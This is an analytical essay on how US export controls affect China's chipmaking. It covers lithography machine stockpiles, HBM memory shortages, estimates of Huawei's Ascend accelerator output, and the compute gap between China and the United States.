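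US controls on chipmaking tools will make it hard for China to build new chip factories, Feldgoise told the *National Journal*, according to CSET. Chinese companies have reduced the effect by buying foreign machines while they could.

Customs records for 2025 understate these purchases. China imported only $2 billion of tools directly from the United States, down more than 34 percent from 2024 and the lowest since 2017. But imports from Singapore rose by more than 17 percent to $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled, both record highs, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American firms such as Applied Materials and KLA make tools in Singapore and can ship them from there. The three largest American toolmakers still earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025.

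Gaps in the rules also helped Chinese firms buy lithography machines. Some advanced DUV machines are banned only for particular Chinese companies, so others can still buy them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* describes Chinese firms as "aggressively acquiring" these machines. It also found that the share of worldwide revenue coming from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 at each toolmaker it examined.

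By October 2026, China had 343 immersion DUV machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7nm-class chips, according to an estimate reported in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026), puts the number at about 350 and describes the machines as in operation. The word "stockpile" is therefore slightly misleading, since most of these machines are probably running in factories.

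On the assumptions used earlier, 270 machines could support 540,000 7nm-class wafers a month, 12 times SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's capacity. Most of the machines do other work, such as making memory and older kinds of chips, but a quarter of them could triple SMIC's capacity. A shortage of lithography machines therefore probably doesn't limit SMIC's output today. Yield, other equipment and the cost of new factories are more likely constraints.

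This narrows what "chokepoint" can mean, though it does not refute Feldgoise and Dohmen. Their data show which machines China could not replace if foreign supplies stopped. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers can keep growing by installing any machines they have in storage and by moving others from older chips to advanced ones. They would have to build or buy the other tools for each new line, but Chinese suppliers have made their largest gains in those tools.

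TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) reported in March that equipment imports were still growing, but more slowly, and were increasingly going to a few centres such as Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. In April, imports of wafer-processing tools were 7 percent lower than a year earlier, which SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) linked to slower growth in capacity.

China's share of ASML's sales has fallen further, from 36 percent in 2024 to 29.1 percent in 2025 and 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Export controls, earlier stockpiling and strong demand elsewhere explain the decline better than competition from Chinese suppliers, to which TrendForce linked the latest drop. Such competition explains foreign suppliers' losses in etching but hardly in lithography, where Chinese firms had 0.2 percent of the world market. Demand has been strong in South Korea, where imports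 of lithography equipment in April were nearly four times as high as a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis.

### Spare parts and servicing

A lithography machine wears out with use. Its laser and optics degrade, its moving parts lose precision, and engineers have to recalibrate it to keep successive patterns aligned. A chipmaker that owns a machine still needs parts and expertise to keep it productive, and ASML supplies much of both.

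The US Congress is considering cutting off this support. The MATCH Act, which supporters have attached to the Senate's defence bill, would ban sales of all immersion machines to China, and the Senate version would also stop servicing, according to @lithos_graphein.

The damage from that would depend on how quickly the machines fail. If Chinese factories lost 10 percent of their 270 most capable machines each year, partly because they took some apart to repair others, they would still have about 159 after five years. That is several times as many as SMIC's current 7nm-class output seems to require. The government could reserve the best machines for AI chips, which would leave fewer for making memory and older chips.

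Machines that kept running without servicing could also align patterns less accurately. SMIC would then process as many wafers as before but get fewer working chips from each, and yields would fall most for large AI dies. A ban on servicing would therefore probably reduce China's output gradually, while a ban on new machines alone might have little effect for years.

### Chinese-made lithography machines

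The most direct challenge to Feldgoise and Dohmen's conclusion came in July 2026, with a report that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion DUV machines of its own design. US chip shares fell on July 27 after the report, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026). *China Daily* is state-owned and was relaying another organisation's report. If the report is right, China has moved well beyond i-line machines to the class SMIC uses for its 7nm-class chips.

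Later evidence points to very low Chinese production of DUV machines. In August, Luke James (2026) put the target at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. TrendForce said Chinese DUV makers were progressing but did not threaten ASML in the near term. In late November, @lithos_graphein still described Chinese toolmakers as racing to build their own versions of the restricted machines.

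After building one working machine, a maker still has to supply factories with many that run day and night and align patterns so consistently that a wafer can move from one machine to another. It also has to supply parts for all of them. Five machines a year would replace less than a fifth of the 27 that Chinese factories would lose in the first year of the example above. Although five is few compared with ASML's 130, five machines as good as ASML's could support 10,000 7nm-class wafers a month on the same assumptions, nearly a quarter of SMIC's estimated capacity. Early Chinese machines are unlikely to be that good.

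A month before the July report, Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to estimate when China would produce lithography machines on a commercial scale. They proposed the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV as starting points for forecasts. They said China might move faster because it has strong state support and can learn from ASML's path. Production of a few machines in 2026 is compatible with their date for DUV but makes an earlier one somewhat more likely.

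EUV is much further off. According to a Reuters investigation summarised by The Korea Times (2026), a team that included former ASML engineers built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, using some components from older, second-hand ASML machines. It had produced no chips by August 2026. Low and colleagues note that a commercial EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, so a prototype built partly from salvaged parts leaves most of the industrial problem unsolved.

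CSET's September update covers sales in 2025, so it cannot be used to check whether the July report was right. A Chinese immersion machine could appear in the data for 2026 at the earliest, and only if its maker had sold it to another company.

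## How many AI accelerators China can build, and what that means for competition with the United States

SMIC's machines and yields determine how many processor dies Huawei can get. To turn those dies into AI accelerators, Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging lines that join the two. The Ascend 910C uses two dies and, according to ChinaTalk's *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, eight stacks of HBM. Its output is therefore

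**910Cs = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packages the lines can assemble)**

If Huawei had three million good dies, four million HBM stacks and enough assembly lines for a million packages, it would run out of HBM after 500,000 packages. If a fifth of those failed, Huawei would have 400,000 chips to sell.

Feldgoise discussed this competition on *Marketplace* on December 5, 2024, three days after the United States announced controls on HBM, according to CSET's *U.S. and China trade more blows in battle for semiconductor chip supremacy* (2024). In May 2026 he contributed to a *New York Times* article on Chinese efforts to replace American AI chips, listed in CSET's *China Seeks A.I. Independence, Weakening Trump’s Leverage* (2026). Most of the counts of accelerators and memory that follow come from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, and none are his.

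### Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025

SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. It forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 2025 production at about 800,000.

Other estimates were much lower. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Chris McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 400,000 as its central case and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. McGuire also wrote that SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000, but SemiAnalysis's own September report gives 805,000. The estimates may differ partly in what they count as Chinese production, since SemiAnalysis included chips with dies that TSMC had made.

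Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, by SemiAnalysis' count. The chips forecast for 2025 required about 1.5 million dies, assuming those that were not 910Cs were 910Bs. The 2024 shipments required between 0.5 and 0.8 million, depending on how many were 910Cs. Even if a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei would have used no more than 2.8 million dies in the two years, so the TSMC dies alone could have covered everything it sold.

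They probably did not, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies. SemiAnalysis expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But sales in those two years are poor evidence of what SMIC could make. McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

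### The HBM stockpile and the December 2024 controls

The Commerce Department announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. It also restricted equipment that China would need to make HBM and put more than 140 Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers on the Entity List. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading HBM firm, was not among them.

Chinese firms used the month's notice to buy memory. The published estimates of their purchases look inconsistent mainly because they cover different things:

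| Stacks of HBM | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 7 million | Samsung's shipments between the announcement and the deadline |
| 11.4 million | All of Samsung's direct shipments to China, including those 7 million |
| 13 million | Shipments from all suppliers, including Samsung's 11.4 million |

All three figures appear in SemiAnalysis' report. Freed and colleagues also give the figure of seven million stacks, which they value at more than $1 billion.

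Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 11.4 million stacks are enough for at most about 1.4 million 910Cs, and 13 million are enough for at most 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million, or 10.4 million stacks. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but if one package in five failed, Huawei used about 7.6 million. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for only 280,000 more 910Cs.

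Some HBM kept arriving after the deadline. SemiAnalysis reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, and believed that the trade stopped after its report. Epoch AI assumes that smuggling continued. It treats unusually high revenue at the two firms as a sign of HBM sales and converts the excess revenue into an amount of memory at $15 per gigabyte. It rightly calls the result highly speculative, since revenue can rise for many other reasons.

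SemiAnalysis estimated that the controls still had a large effect. It calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM.

### CXMT's progress towards HBM3

The stockpiled memory was mostly HBM2E, an older generation. CXMT planned to begin mass production of the next generation, HBM3, in 2026 and had reportedly sent samples to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Development problems later delayed the project to the second half of the year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

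Notebookcheck reported that CXMT could process about 200,000 wafers a month and was on track for 350,000 by the end of 2026, but nearly all of that capacity makes ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM production was 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates in its own model.

In September 2026 Epoch AI described CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, as only beginning to increase their output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei scheduled its 950DT chip, which needs memory of at least HBM3 class, for the last quarter of 2026, so Chinese HBM3 is at best in an early stage of volume production. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so memory that CXMT starts making in December 2026 will reach customers around May 2027.

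### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The company expects to ship the same number, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The table divides these chips by the source of their memory. Its last column converts them into H100-equivalents, which measure peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Figures are rounded.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
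|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The estimate for the 910C exceeds 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 left more of the stockpile for 2026.

SemiAnalysis had forecast that output would fall in 2026. It expected CXMT to make about two million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and thought Huawei could not make a million chips without more foreign HBM. Its forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. Its forecast for total output was too low, mainly because Huawei put slower memory in half its chips, an option SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

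Huawei made the slower memory useful by splitting the work of running a model between two chips. The 950PR handles prefill, in which the model processes a user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. The 950DT handles decode, in which the model writes its answer piece by piece and has to reread its parameters for each piece. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's, while the 950DT's delivers 4 terabytes. This lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for decode, which needs it most.

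The new chips also have smaller dies. The 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. The 910C's dies are well above the 456 square millimetres of the original 910's, which counts against the idea that Huawei shrank the 910B's die to save wafers. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, 7 percent of the 910C's dies would be free of defects, compared with 20 percent of the 950's.

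At that defect density, a wafer would yield about 28 flawless 950 dies. Huawei needs around 2.7 million dies for its 950s in 2026 if a fifth of packages fail, so SMIC would have to process about 8,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so memory would run short long before dies did. But Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, where defects may be more common. At 0.8 defects per square centimetre, the same output would take about 39,000 wafers a month. Huawei can sell some imperfect dies, so it would need fewer wafers in both cases, but a shortage of dies is still possible.

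### The argument of *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*

In a July 2024 op-ed, CSET analysts Feldgoise and Dohmen, writing with Kupchan, argued that restrictions on chips and tools would do little to slow China's military modernisation but could slow the spread of AI through its economy for a time. The HBM controls did not yet exist.

They pointed out that most weapons use older chips, which the controls do not cover, and that China's armed forces could use stockpiled, smuggled or domestic chips for the rest. For example, they wrote that 3,500 smuggled H100s could train a relatively advanced language model in 11 minutes. That is far too short for a full training run. Even at peak speed, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations in that time, less than 1 percent of the roughly 3 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would need two to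 three days to train such a model. Their broader point still holds, because that would be fast enough for a military.

Their economic argument was that China would use up its stockpiles and then lack the chips to deploy AI widely. But the controls would give Chinese factories a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, and those toolmakers would spend the revenue on research. American and allied firms would lose sales and have less to invest. The authors therefore advised Washington to put less effort into holding China back and more into American innovation. They wanted more money for basic research and training, and for alternatives to conventional chips, such as light-based and quantum computing.

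Purchases of Chinese tools since then support the op-ed's claim about incentives, but they don't show how much Beijing would have spent without the controls. The expected damage to foreign firms has been slower to appear, and American toolmakers still had large revenues in China in fiscal 2025. The op-ed also focused on fabrication and left out memory. Memory became the tightest limit on Huawei, and a Chinese lithography machine would not by itself give the company more HBM.

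### Whether Huawei is catching up

McGuire drew the opposite policy conclusion, arguing that Washington should keep its controls because Huawei was falling further behind. By his comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's roadmaps, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He noted that the 950 would be slower than the 910C and took this as a possible sign of trouble at SMIC, and the smaller dies are consistent with that.

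Feldgoise's central forecasts of Huawei's output now look too low. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 matches his aggressive case, and its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is midway between his central case of one million and his aggressive case of two million. This hardly affects his conclusion, because even in the aggressive case Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates give a slightly lower percentage, with Huawei producing 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million.

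Others emphasise how much China has achieved. AEI's *In the chip war, export bans have worked* describes Huawei as "on the cusp of producing advanced AI chips by the millions". Foreign Policy In Focus' *The chip war with China is failing* points to Huawei's new factories in Shenzhen. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. These claims are compatible with McGuire's, because Huawei can nearly double its output and still fall further behind Nvidia if Nvidia's output grows faster.

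Epoch AI expects the gap to remain large until at least 2030, though its causes will change. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China's own suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce nearly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei can with Chinese HBM. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, which would leave a total gap of about 100 times.

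Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get in China in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

Huawei may do better in some uses than these figures suggest. Measured by memory bandwidth, its 2028 output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's rather than 1 percent. It also plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system in late 2026 and 15,488 in late 2027, though data will travel more slowly between distant chips. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster version of its roadmap in September. The faster schedule does not increase the supply of memory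 Huawei needs to build the new designs.

### The Horinger data centre

Production estimates rely heavily on leaks and modelling, but large data centres are visible from space. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could use. They inferred which buildings were running from moving fans and water vapour.

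They estimated that the site was running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s and a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building for Ascend 950s opens.

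The Horinger campus holds about 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so estimated production is at least large enough to fill it. But this is a weak check, because Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to decide which chips were inside. China's total also can't be worked out from one site. Two other Chinese data centres probably match it or slightly exceed it, and the rest of China's chips are spread among many smaller ones.

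### Foreign chips and Chinese models

Chinese companies have much more computing power than Chinese factories provide, because they also import chips, smuggle them and rent them in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. It projects that the gap will peak at sevenfold in 2027 if Washington allows Chinese firms to rent computing power from American cloud companies. The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 is much larger, at 25-fold, but that figure covers a single year's production, while Rhodium's covers accumulated chips.

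Access to foreign chips could easily matter more than Huawei's progress over the next few years. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has better memory. McGuire considered a scenario in which China bought three million H200s in 2026, more than three times Huawei's output for the year. In November 2026, however, the Commerce Department restricted access to rented chips with a rule that stops Chinese AI developers from using American chips in overseas data centres.

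In Rhodium Group's strict enforcement scenario, which also ends the H200 sales, the gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but 5 times if it grows quickly. The 2024 op-ed describes a similar trade-off, in which strict controls give the United States a larger lead at first, but how long it lasts depends on how much Chinese factories produce.

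The quality of Chinese AI models is weak evidence of what China's chip factories can produce. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the models could lag competitors by up to nine months, a much shorter gap than the three to four years between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on hand, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which takes less computing power than starting from scratch.

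A chip shortage more directly limits how many customers a company can serve. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). McGuire had argued that China made too few chips to build large data centres both at home and abroad.
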